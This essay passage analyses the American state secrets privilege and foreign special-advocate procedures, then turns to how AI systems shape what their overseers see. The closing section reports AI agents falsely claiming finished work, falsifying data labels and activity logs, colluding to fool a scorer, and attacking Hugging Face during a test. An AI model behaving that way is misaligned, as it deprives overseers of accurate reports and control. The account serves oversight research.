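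This difference matters when judging whether the privilege is rare. In *The SSPA*, testimony to Congress against a similar bill, Grossman (2009), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that it was. He put Chesney's total at 89 and found ten later opinions, seven from 2007 and three from 2008, though by his own account two of the ten did not directly rule on a claim. But more than 50 suits over warrantless surveillance by telephone companies and the National Security Agency emerged between 2006 and 2009, and the courts gathered many of them before one judge, so a single opinion could cover dozens of lawsuits.

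Cassman (2015) assembled the largest count, more than 300 cases, in *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe*. He started from an archive at Georgetown University, corrected its errors and removed duplicates, and later published the data for others to check. He found that parties invoked the doctrine much more often after September 11, 2001. When the government was a party, though, courts upheld and rejected its claims at roughly the same rate as before. In suits between private parties, courts mostly stopped ruling on secrecy claims.

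| Study | What it counted | Period | Number | How judges ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Pallitto | Reported cases | 1953–2001 | 55 | Inspected the documents in under a third |
| Chesney | Published opinions that rule on a claim | 1954–2006 | 89 | Granted 33 of 42 requests for dismissal since 1971 |
| Donohue | Cases in which the government made a claim, whether or not a published opinion followed | 2001–2009 | More than 100 | Studied mainly how the government and companies used the claim |
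| Cassman | Cases involving the doctrine, including criminal ones | Before and after September 2001 | More than 300 | Upheld the government's claims at a steady rate |

These counts cannot include suits that were never filed. A lawyer who has read the ruling against Khaled El-Masri may well turn away a client with a similar claim, and there would be no record of that decision.

### What a success rate can show

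Suppose the government makes 100 claims, 20 of them unfounded. Judges mostly trust the declarations and accept 95% of the sound claims and 90% of the unfounded ones, so 94 claims succeed, 76 sound and 18 unfounded. If the judges instead read the documents before ruling, and this cuts the share of unfounded claims they accept to 30%, they still accept 76 sound claims but only six unfounded ones, for a total of 82.

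Reading the documents has prevented twelve wrong results and lowered the success rate by only twelve points. A researcher who knew only that 94% of claims had succeeded could not tell whether 18 of the claims were unfounded or none were, because the rate would also be 94% if officials never made an unfounded claim and judges mistakenly rejected six sound ones in every hundred.

A lower success rate is no easier to interpret. Grossman reported that courts granted the relief the government wanted 83% of the time under Bill Clinton and 65% of the time under George W. Bush up to 2006, or 60% with 2007 and 2008 included. He took this as a sign that judges were becoming less deferential. In the invented example, the rate could be 60% because officials were abusing the privilege, making 54 unfounded claims out of 100 while judges read as carefully as before. It could also be 60% because newly suspicious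 judges were putting real secrets at risk, rejecting 22 of the 80 sound claims along with 18 of the 20 unfounded ones, while officials made no more unfounded claims than before.

Grossman explained this partly by a change in the mix of cases, since many of Bush's losses came in suits over warrantless surveillance. That fits Cassman's finding, from a larger dataset, that judges were more sceptical in cases about searches and wiretaps than in most others.

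Grossman also argued that published opinions would reveal any misuse, because people tend to appeal outrageous results. This argument holds only for abuse that the plaintiff can see. The *Reynolds* widows took their case to the Supreme Court, and its opinion became one of the most discussed in the field, but they still did not know what the accident report contained. Cassman concluded that the data alone revealed "no obvious abuse" by either the government or the courts. He added that how often courts uphold claims, and the circumstances in which they do so, often conflict with basic democratic principles.

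A better study would look at the quality of each claim as well as its result. Perlin (2020) tried this for freedom-of-information suits over classified records, where he says the exemption has "proven nearly impenetrable". He graded the agencies' submissions to the court and compared the grades with the outcomes, to test the common suspicion that judges rubber-stamp whatever they receive. These grades still measure how well an official explained the danger, so a well-written submission could score highly even if the danger didn't exist.

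A successful secrecy claim also doesn't show whether the plaintiff was wronged. *The state secrets privilege keeps some claims from ever being heard* (Burgess, 2006) reports that the trial judge dismissed El-Masri's suit but agreed that El-Masri should be compensated if his allegations were true. The judge never considered whether they were, and every count records the case as a claim upheld.

### How much secret material needs to be secret

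The 20 unfounded claims in the example are hypothetical. The nearest thing to real evidence is the estimates of people who have read a great deal of classified material and thought much of it harmless. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, estimated in 1991 that only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

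These are impressions, not measurements, and they range from half to nine-tenths. They do come from insiders with no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The interagency appeals panel's decisions are firmer evidence. Since 1996, the panel has released all or part of most documents that requesters appealed to it after an agency refused. But requesters choose those documents, and many are decades old, so the panel's record can't be generalized to recent intelligence reports.

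In 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, arguing that parts of them would gravely damage national security. The Court refused, and the newspapers published them. In 1989 Griswold wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication, and that anyone with experience of classified material soon notices "massive overclassification". His prediction could be checked because he lost the case. When a court accepts a secrecy claim, the documents stay closed and nobody finds out whether the predicted harm would have followed.

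The department head's signature and the Justice Department's screening should remove many weak state secrets claims, so it would be a mistake to conclude that half of all claims are unfounded. These checks work less well when everyone who reviews a claim relies on the same mistaken description of the file.

### What the accident report contained

Nobody checked the *Reynolds* claim against the Air Force's accident report for half a century. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judy Loether, whose father was one of the engineers killed, came across it through the internet.

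The investigators had found that the Air Force had not fitted the engine heat shields its own technical orders required, and that the civilians on board had not been properly briefed on how to escape. The report mentioned that the plane was carrying secret equipment, which newspapers had already reported in 1948, but did not describe it. The widows' lawyers would have learned from the report exactly which safety order the Air Force had ignored. This seems a good example of Kirkpatrick's worry that a lawyer who had not read the papers would not know what to ask the surviving crew.

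Chesney, who thought the privilege had deep historical roots, regarded this as the great flaw in Vinson's opinion. Vinson applied the words "reasonable danger" both to whether disclosing details of the equipment would harm national security and to whether the report contained any such details. Chesney thought it made sense for judges to defer to officials about the harm, but a judge can find out what the report contains by reading it. He would have let a judge skip the reading only when it was perfectly obvious that the secret was there, as when a plaintiff asks for the design of a weapon. Even then, he wanted judges to hesitate if they could black out the sensitive lines.

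Loether and other relatives asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the justices, but the Court refused. They then filed *Herring v. United States* in Philadelphia. To win, they had to prove fraud on the court, meaning that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud aimed at the court itself and had actually deceived it. Lawyers' mistakes and careless affidavits do not qualify. Judge Legrome Davis dismissed the suit in September 2004, the appeals court affirmed a year later, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

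Both courts thought the Air Force's statements could be read as true. The Secretary had objected to disclosing anything about the mission or the plane's performance, not only its electronic equipment. Davis wrote that details of flight mechanics, "B-29 glitches, and technical remedies" could have endangered national security in the wrong hands. The appeals judges added that even on a narrower reading, the report showed that the mission needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher, which a Soviet spy might have found useful.

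Davis may have had a point. By 1948 the Soviet Union was already flying its own copy of the B-29, developed from captured aircraft, so the plane's basic design was hardly a secret. But Soviet engineers might still have found it useful to read how the Americans had dealt with engine fires. The remedy was the heat shields, so if Davis was right, the sensitive part of the report was also the proof of negligence. The widows would then have lost even if Kirkpatrick had read every page and accepted the Air Force's explanation.

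Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress whom the Senate committee quoted, concluded that the justices had relied entirely on officials' assertions about documents they never looked at. The committee thought the declassified report cast serious doubt on the idea that the whole report was a state secret. But Grossman told Congress that history had confirmed the claim was appropriate, and that the report contained details about the electronic equipment.

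Grossman goes further than the courts, which decided that nobody had proved a lie. The claim could still have been honest, arguable and wrong. Elsea and Liu quote Davis as thinking that the report held enough intelligence to justify the claim, "if not about the secret equipment or mission", then about Air Force engineering. But Vinson had accepted the claim because of the equipment. The Air Force might have had a case for protecting its engine repairs, but it never had to make that case to a judge who knew that the report was about them.

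### A form filled in backwards

In January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport to fly home with her daughter. She had recently had surgery and needed a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the no-fly list. She was allowed to leave the next day, but the State Department then revoked her visa, so she could not return to finish her work at Stanford. She sued in 2006.

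The government fought the suit for years and eventually claimed the state secrets privilege. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder assured the court that the claim complied with his own policy, which forbids using the privilege to conceal administrative error. That September, Ibrahim's lawyers deposed Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent who had filled in a watchlist form for her in November 2004. He was supposed to tick the lists on which she should *not* be placed, but he did the reverse. He had put her on the no-fly list by mistake and did not learn this until the deposition.

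Judge William Alsup tried the case that December, closed the courtroom for parts of it, and excluded some classified evidence. In January 2014 he ruled for Ibrahim and ordered the government to correct its records. He had read the classified reasons for later visa refusals and thought they would justify those refusals if accurate. But the government conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat and that human error had put her on the list.

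Holder probably did not know that Kelley had made a mistake, since Kelley did not know either. A judge could have read the form in private and seen nothing odd, because a form with the wrong boxes ticked looks much like a correct one. Someone had to ask Kelley what he had meant to do, and that would not have happened if Alsup had granted the government's request to end the suit.

### Statements that were untrue

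Richard Horn, the drug agent who sued over a wiretap in Burma, eventually proved that someone had misled the court. Judge Lamberth had dismissed the suit partly because one defendant, Arthur Brown, was supposedly a covert CIA officer whose identity was secret. When the appeals court revived the claim against a State Department official in 2007, it left Brown out of the case for the same reason.

The CIA had ended Brown's cover in 2002. Agency lawyers learned this in 2005, while the appeal was pending, but did not tell the judges. The government informed Lamberth in 2008. He brought Brown back into the case and found in 2009 that CIA lawyers had committed fraud on the court. The government settled with Horn for $3 million. The claim was sound when the agency first made it but later became false, which is a good argument for the continuing checks that Attorney General Garland later required.

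In 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent neo-Nazi who was also an informant for MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service. The man, known in court as X, had attacked his girlfriend with a machete. In 2022 the government went to the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying him. An MI5 witness told the judge that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that anyone is an agent, including in its dealings with the BBC. MI5 repeated this claim in two other sets of proceedings, including a complaint by his former girlfriend against the service.

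MI5's evidence was false, because one of its officers had telephoned De Simone in 2020 and told him that X was an agent, hoping to talk him out of the story. De Simone had recorded one of the calls. MI5 had to admit the error and apologise after the BBC challenged its evidence, and the affair became public in February 2025. Two official inquiries, one internal and one by a former head of the government's legal service, found no deliberate lie.

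In July 2025 a High Court panel led by the Lady Chief Justice, England's most senior judge, refused to rely on either inquiry because of serious flaws in how they were conducted. The judges criticised MI5 for explaining itself bit by bit and only under pressure from the court. They called for a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent judge who oversees the intelligence services, and said it was too early to decide whether to begin contempt proceedings.

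The false evidence may not have changed the result on X's name. In 2022 the judge had blocked publication of the name mainly because people might try to kill X, and that danger did not depend on what MI5 had told a journalist. The error mattered more to the former girlfriend, because MI5 had used the policy to avoid telling her whether X was its agent. In *Zubaydah*, the American justices gave great weight to the CIA's practice of never confirming such things. MI5's false evidence shows that a court may need to check an agency's account of its own silence like any other statement of fact.

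### How the errors surfaced

Horn's was the only case in which government lawyers reported the error, though they also reported most of the errors that misled the surveillance court. Discovery was quickest in the case where an outsider had his own record of what had happened, and slowest in the one where a family had to wait for the file itself.

| Error | How it came out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
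| The *Reynolds* accident report was said to endanger military secrets, but did not describe the secret equipment | An engineer's daughter found the declassified report | About 50 years |
| Publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely harm the country | Newspapers published them, and the lawyer who had made the argument later withdrew it | 18 years |
| Rahinah Ibrahim belonged on the no-fly list | Her lawyers questioned the agent who had filled in the form | Nearly 9 years |
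| Arthur Brown was still a covert officer | The government told the judge | About 6 years after his cover ended |
| MI5 had never told the BBC that X was an agent | The journalist had recorded a call | About 3 years |

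## Giving secret evidence an opponent: special advocates, cleared lawyers and reform bills

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers found the mistake on the watchlist form by questioning the agent who had filled it in. When a judge hears secret evidence from the government alone, no opposing lawyer is there to ask such questions. Britain, Canada and, in a few kinds of case, the United States have tried letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence and challenge it on behalf of someone who may not see it.

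### Britain stops taking the minister's word

On June 1, 1939, the submarine *Thetis* sank in Liverpool Bay during its diving trials. It had 103 men on board and took in too much water through its torpedo tubes, according to *Notable cases (4)* on a legal blog (ObiterJ, 2019). Ninety-nine of the men died. Their families sued the builder, Cammell Laird, and asked for documents that included the submarine's plans. The minister in charge of the navy objected.

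In 1942 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges must accept a minister's objection to disclosing documents if he makes it in the proper form. Lord Simon wrote in *Duncan v Cammell, Laird and Company Limited (Discovery)* that the public interest "must be preferred to any private consideration". He expected the minister to have read the documents himself and told ministers not to object merely to avoid criticism, but he gave judges no way to enforce this.

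In *Reynolds*, Vinson cited the British decision and borrowed some of its formalities, but insisted that the judge decide whether the claim was justified. In Britain, ministers kept the final say. In January 1953, six weeks before the *Reynolds* ruling, MPs asked the Attorney General to advise departments to relax their practice. According to Hansard (1953), the record of Parliament's debates, he replied that claiming the privilege was a policy question for the minister concerned.

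Ministers came to use this power to withhold whole classes of routine paperwork. Michael Conway, a probationary police constable, was acquitted of stealing a torch and sued the superintendent who had prosecuted him. Both men wanted the police reports on Conway in evidence, but the Home Secretary objected that such reports had to stay confidential. In *Conway v. Rimmer* (1968) the House of Lords held that a judge may read disputed documents in private and weigh the harm of disclosing them against the harm to justice of withholding them. The Lords then read the reports and ordered their release.

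Lord Reid still wanted judges to give a minister's view full weight, and to accept it where judicial experience did not equip them to assess his reasons. He thought the court had been right to protect the submarine's plans. But British judges became much less reluctant to inspect the evidence themselves. In *Burmah Oil Ltd v Governor and Company of the Bank of England* (1979), Lord Keith said that private inspection in a doubtful case was not itself harmful to the public interest, whereas Vinson had warned that showing secrets even to a judge alone could endanger them.

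The British rule, now called public interest immunity, also differs from the American privilege in letting a litigant's need for evidence outweigh the danger of disclosing it. If the judge upholds the immunity, neither side may use the document. The government may therefore be unable to use a good defence that depends on secret evidence.

### The government asks to use its secrets

Former Guantánamo prisoners and others sued MI5 and other parts of the British government, alleging complicity in their detention and mistreatment abroad. The government said it might hold 250,000 relevant documents and might need three years to decide which ones it could properly withhold. It proposed instead a "closed material procedure", in which it would file a secret defence and rely on secret evidence, and special advocates would represent the claimants at closed hearings.

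The government's lawyer, Jonathan Crow, argued that immunity made trials less accurate by removing relevant evidence. He said it also helped the party that held the documents, which still knew their contents, and could force a judge to choose between leaving the government defenceless and refusing to try the case. An appeals court had refused to try such a case in 2001, when it struck out a police informer's claim for payment because a fair trial would have exposed confidential police information. The Totten bar would block a claim like this in America in much the same way.

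The claimants in *Al Rawi and others (Respondents) v The Security Service and others (Appellants)* (2011) settled on confidential terms before the UK Supreme Court ruled. The judges still decided the case, and agreed that courts could not replace public interest immunity with a closed procedure on their own authority. Lord Dyson wrote that a party has a right to know the case against him and answer it, and that only Parliament could take that right away. Special advocates could reduce the unfairness but not cure it. Lord Kerr added that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

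Parliament then created the procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013, although its Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Legislative Scrutiny* that the government had not produced evidence of a significant and growing number of cases that needed it.

Under the Act, a judge can allow closed applications in a lawsuit only if she finds that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. She must then let the government withhold any material whose disclosure would damage national security, however much the other side needs it, though she must consider requiring a summary. The government may still rely on the withheld material, so a claimant can lose because of evidence he never sees. If the judge refuses a request to withhold material and the government still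 does not disclose it, she can bar the government from relying on it or make it concede a point.

### What a special advocate does

The idea of special advocates came partly from Canada, where a committee reviewing security cases had used lawyers with security clearances. The European Court of Human Rights pointed to the Canadian practice in 1996, when it found that Britain had given a man facing deportation too little protection. The next year, Parliament set up a special immigration tribunal with special advocates. They now work in civil cases too.

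1. A government law officer appoints a barrister with a security clearance. She represents the excluded party's interests, but she does not answer to him as his own lawyer does.
2. She reads the open papers and meets him and his lawyers. She has to ask whatever she may need to know before she learns what the secret evidence is.
3. The government gives her the secret material. After that she normally cannot consult him or his lawyers. The law firm HCC Lawyers notes that this applies even if she thinks it would help her answer the government's case.
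4. She argues in private that more of the material should be open. She might show that a newspaper has already published a fact, or that a summary would hide the source.
5. In the closed hearing she questions the government's witnesses and challenges the remaining secret evidence.
6. The judge may write both an open judgment and a closed one. The excluded party reads only the open one.

The judge can permit contact after the third step, but the government learns of the proposed question and may object, and advocates rarely ask. The ban exists because a question can reveal a secret. If an advocate asked, "Were you at the café on March 4?", the man would learn that somebody had seen him there, and might work out who. The ban also means that an advocate who finds an unfamiliar name in the file often cannot find out whether it belongs to a terrorist.

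When a court hears evidence in secret, even the winning party may learn little about the case. In the lecture *Fairness and National Security*, Singh (2020), an appeals judge, recalled a case from his years as a barrister in which the court shut him and his client out for most of the day, then told them that the client's appeal had succeeded.

### The duty to give the gist

In *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. It held that a detainee must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions, even if the supporting evidence stays secret.

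The judges gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi or another reason for being there, and the advocate can use his answer without his learning who informed on him. In some of the cases before it, the court found that detainees could not respond effectively. The government had openly alleged that they raised money for terrorism and had shown that large sums passed through bank accounts, but it kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The detainees could therefore explain the money but could not answer the claim that it was linked to terrorism.

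The summary that meets this duty is called the gist. A few months later, Britain's highest court applied the rule to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government then abandoned some orders rather than reveal more.

The duty to provide a gist does not cover every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused, by eight to one, to require a gist for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and alleged discrimination. His liberty was not at stake. Yet a gist matters just as much to an accurate result in a job dispute, because the special advocate still needs the claimant's answers.

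### What the advocates think of it

Special advocates have caught mistakes in secret evidence. In 2006 it emerged that the government had given Britain's immigration tribunal contradictory secret accounts of the same false passport in two cases. One barrister noticed only because they happened to be the special advocate in both. A judge hearing either case alone would have had no reason to doubt the evidence.

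The advocates have been among the procedure's severest critics. When ministers proposed extending it in 2011, most of the advocates called it inherently unfair in a joint response. Ten years later, 33 of them made a joint submission to the official review of the 2013 Act. Together they had worked on every case under the Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), which one of them wrote. Over the years they have complained about late disclosure, thin staffing, the ban on contact, and the difficulty of finding an expert to contradict the government's. They would benefit from better support, but they also earn fees from these cases and so have a reason to praise the system.

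The Act required a review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018, but the government moved slowly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*, Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, began the review in February 2021 and finished it that December. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) pointed out that the special advocates publicly answered the government's submission while that submission was still unpublished.

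Ouseley's recommendations included better support for the advocates. The government did not respond in full until 2024. The response's foreword praised his work and said that the procedure properly balanced open justice with national security. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), a barrister who had been a special advocate since 2002, complained of "open-ended declarations of intent" and said he would return to the role only if Ouseley's proposals were carried out. The system relies on a few dozen cleared volunteers and can stall if they stop accepting cases.

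Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement, because the judgments that would show how often an advocate changed the result are secret. They can at least count the cases, because the Act requires yearly reports on the procedure's use. The Bingham Centre's *Closed Material Procedures under the Justice and Security Act 2013* attributes the greater detail of later reports to the Centre's criticism of the first. The US Justice Department has published no regular count of its secrecy claims.

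### Canada's security certificates

Two Canadian ministers can sign a certificate declaring that a foreigner is a danger to national security. A judge then decides whether the certificate is reasonable, and if the judge upholds it, the government can deport the person. Until 2008, the judge heard the secret evidence from the government alone and gave the person a summary.

Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, and two other men challenged this system, and in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007) the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held it unconstitutional. The judge could not make up for the missing opponent, because she did not know what the named person would have said. The Court gave Parliament a year to write a new law, which added special advocates. They need the judge's permission to speak to the named person after reading the file, but unlike most of their British colleagues, they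 have a realistic chance of getting it.

Canada's intelligence service had destroyed its notes of interviews with Charkaoui and kept only summaries, a problem no advocate could have solved alone. In a second ruling, in 2008, the Court held that the service must keep its original notes and give them to the ministers and the judge, who could then check the summaries against them.

The government soon lost a case under the new system. In 2009 a judge ordered the release of some of the secret evidence against Charkaoui. The ministers withdrew that evidence, admitted that the rest could not support the certificate, and lost the certificate. In another certificate case the same year, against Mohamed Harkat, it came out that the service had not told the court that an informant had failed a lie-detector test. Harkat still lost, and in 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the revised law, adding that the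 named person must always receive a minimum amount of information about the case against him.

### Cleared lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners

In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could ask a federal judge whether their detention was lawful. The judges in Washington let the prisoners' own lawyers read much of the classified evidence if the lawyers obtained security clearances and worked in a secure office. The lawyers could not tell their clients what they had read but could keep visiting them. This is a large advantage over the British system, because a lawyer who has read an accusation can still ask the client general questions about his life that are relevant to it.

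Fouad Al Rabiah, a Kuwaiti airline engineer, had confessed to helping Osama bin Laden. The government relied heavily on his confessions, and its lawyers presented them as credible. In 2009 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected them and ordered his release, after the evidence showed that his interrogators had not believed them either. A judge reading the file alone might have found the contradiction, but Al Rabiah's lawyers had a strong reason to look for it.

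Prisoners won most of the early rulings. In 2011, in the case of the Yemeni prisoner Adnan Latif, the appeals court in Washington told judges to apply the presumption of regularity to intelligence reports. Judges had to assume that a report accurately recorded what a source said unless the prisoner showed otherwise, though they did not have to assume that the source was telling the truth. Judge David Tatel dissented because the report had been written in a war zone through an interpreter, in conditions likely to cause errors. Prisoners rarely won after that. The strongest cases may have been heard first, but the presumption also makes it harder for a cleared lawyer to challenge a report.

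### The removal court's first case

Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to deport suspected terrorists using classified evidence, and for thirty years no administration brought it a case. Lawyers had long doubted that it was constitutional. Law Dork's *The Trump admin DOJ went to a secretive deportation court this week* quotes a 1998 Senate staff report warning that "the wrong case" could lead judges to strike down the court.

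The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2023) begins with a secret application. If a judge finds probable cause, she holds a public hearing but reads the classified evidence in private, without the defence. The government must write an unclassified summary, which she approves only if it lets the accused prepare a defence. If the summary is inadequate, the government has 15 days to improve it. If the revised summary is also inadequate, the case normally ends. It continues without a summary only if she finds that the person's presence in the country and the summary would each be likely to cause serious and irreparable harm.

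A lawful permanent resident may have a special attorney, a lawyer with a clearance who challenges the classified evidence in private, only if she does not receive an adequate summary of that evidence. People without that status cannot have one at all. A special attorney who tells the client about the evidence faces 10 to 25 years in prison. Oddly, a resident who does receive an adequate summary has nobody on her side who has read the evidence behind it.

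The Justice Department filed its first application on July 15, 2026. Judge Joan Ericksen questioned its lawyers the next day and, in the court's first order, told them to submit more information. The case concerned Nazira Haji Zada, an Afghan permanent resident in Texas whose son and son-in-law had planned a mass shooting for the Islamic State. Prosecutors said she had supported the plot and raised money for it, but they never charged her with a crime.

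On August 20 she conceded that she was an "alien terrorist" and agreed to go. WYSO's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026) reported that her lawyers said they had not been allowed to review the evidence. CBS News' *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported* reported that the Justice Department said it had given them half a terabyte of documents. These statements could both be true if the documents did not include the classified evidence. Her concession ended the case before any judge ruled on whether the court's procedure is constitutional, and before anyone could see how well the special attorney would work.

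Homeland Security News Wire's *How the Alien Terrorist Removal Court Could Be Good* distrusts the administration's motives but argues that the court could lead to better procedures for immigrants. This is plausible, since the court's judges are independent of the executive and Ericksen did not approve the first application she saw. But an innocent person who cannot find out what she must disprove may rationally choose to accept deportation.

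### The State Secrets Protection Act

American reformers wanted to bring some of these methods into ordinary civil suits. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter introduced the State Secrets Protection Act in January 2008, and Representative Jerrold Nadler sponsored similar bills in the House. The Senate bill had three main parts:

- The judge would have to read the evidence that the government wanted to withhold, or a sample if there was too much. She could admit lawyers with clearances to the hearing, or appoint one to represent a party who had none.
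- If a safe substitute could give the other side a substantially equivalent chance to argue its case, the government would have to provide it. If it refused in a suit against itself, the judge would decide the disputed point against it.
- She could not dismiss a suit over secrecy until the parties had gathered the evidence that was not secret. Even then she would need to find that no adequate substitute was possible and that losing the evidence would substantially impair a valid defence.

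The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2008 and the House committee approved Nadler's version in 2009, but neither chamber passed it. Holder's internal policy, issued in September 2009, probably weakened the case for a statute. Nadler reintroduced the bill several times without success.

#### The objection that secrets would leak

Attorney General Michael Mukasey told senators in 2008 that the bill would give judges decisions about national security that belong to the executive. There is also some basis for the fear that each extra reader of secret evidence adds risk. In 2009 guards at Guantánamo found photographs of CIA officers in prisoners' cells. The prisoners' defence lawyers had obtained the photographs while trying to identify interrogators. Investigators concluded that the lawyers had broken no law, but traced a covert officer's name to John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer,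 who pleaded guilty to disclosing it.

However, the defence had learned the officer's name through a journalist, not from files that a court had opened to its lawyers. The bill would also have let the government withhold any document. It would have penalised the government only if a judge had found that a safe substitute existed and the government would not provide it, and the government could have appealed immediately. A judge might still approve a substitute that reveals more than she realises, which is a reason to hear the government's experts carefully first.

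#### The objection that secret justice would become normal

Civil liberties groups worry instead that once closed hearings are available, officials will ask for them whenever open evidence is inconvenient. They also worry that judges will accept secret evidence more readily because a lawyer has questioned it, and that the lawyer's presence may make an unfair hearing look fair.

Defenders reply that a partly secret trial is better than none. The strength of that reply depends on what would otherwise happen. People who sued the British government after Parliament changed the law in 2013 lost a protection, because public interest immunity would have kept the government from using its secrets against them. The *Al Rawi* claimants had settled while that protection still applied. An American court dismissed Khaled El-Masri's suit because of the same kind of evidence, so even a closed hearing with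 a special advocate would have been an improvement for him. A closed procedure is much easier to defend if judges may use it only with the plaintiff's consent and only to save a claim they would otherwise have to dismiss. Lord Mance and Lady Hale, two of the judges in *Al Rawi*, would have allowed it on roughly those terms.

### Who bears the cost of secrecy

| Design | Who sees the secret evidence | Who argues against it | Who loses if it stays secret |
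|---|---|---|---|
| US state secrets privilege | At most the judge | Nobody who has read it | Usually the plaintiff |
| British public interest immunity | The judge, if she inspects it | Nobody who has read it | Whichever side needed it |
| British closed procedure (2013 Act) | The judge and a special advocate | The advocate, usually unable to consult the excluded party | Usually the excluded party, since the government may still use it |
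| Canadian certificates since 2008 | The judge and special advocates | The advocates, who may consult the named person if the judge agrees | The named person, unless the government must withdraw it |
| Guantánamo detention cases | The judge and the prisoner's cleared lawyers | Those lawyers, who keep meeting the prisoner but cannot reveal it | The prisoner, who cannot answer it himself |
| Alien Terrorist Removal Court | The judge, and a special attorney for a permanent resident if no summary is possible | The special attorney, if there is one | The accused, unless the case ends for lack of an adequate summary |
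| State Secrets Protection Act (never passed) | The judge, and cleared lawyers if she admits them | Those lawyers | The government if it refuses a safe substitute, otherwise often the plaintiff |

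## How AI systems shape what their overseers see

Courts use cleared lawyers and special advocates because a judge who hears from one party learns only what that party presents. People who oversee an AI system are often in the same position, since most of what they know about it comes from the system itself or from the company that built it.

The overseer might be an engineer, an outside tester or a government institute. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, to repair a faulty program overnight. In the morning she has the agent's report that the program works. She may also have its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote out before acting, and a log of the commands it ran. Her colleagues will have tested the model beforehand and recorded how it behaved. If the log runs to thousands of pages, she will probably read a summary or a grade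 produced by another AI model.

Records of an AI agent's behaviour can go wrong in the same four ways as a government agency's file. The agent's report may misstate what happened. The engineer may see only a selection of the evidence, because the agent's chain of thought omits the consideration that decided the matter or a test captures only its good behaviour. A summary can leave out an important detail. The company can withhold the log from everyone outside it.

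The cause of the distortion also matters. A model may mislead on purpose, in the limited sense that the false impression serves its goal. Training may also produce a misleading record as a side effect, for example by rewarding correct answers but not faithful accounts of how the model reached them. And the company's staff may decide what outsiders see.

### False reports and altered logs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test counted false reports on coding tasks, such as claims to have finished work or run checks. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misreported about four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times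 as often as Astra. OpenAI had picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to complete the task and to reading instructions too permissively, which suggests a side effect of training. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found behaviour that looks more deliberate. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs, though about 34 runs with false labels would be expected at the earlier rate. Accidental errors would be unlikely to disappear in this way. When testers asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or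 withheld corrections.

An activity log should settle such disputes, because the agent's computer records the commands automatically. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into software through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages and looked together for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

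Three outside researchers examined the transcripts, the full records of what each agent reasoned and did. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts and that at least a fifth of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with theirs.

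The agents falsified records on purpose. Some wrote out plans for a fake record, and in every case the investigators saw, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not a human reader. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsifying entries, but they could not rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to spot.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper arguing that reading chains of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. An agent that plans to fake a result may write the plan in its chain of thought, where an overseer can read it.

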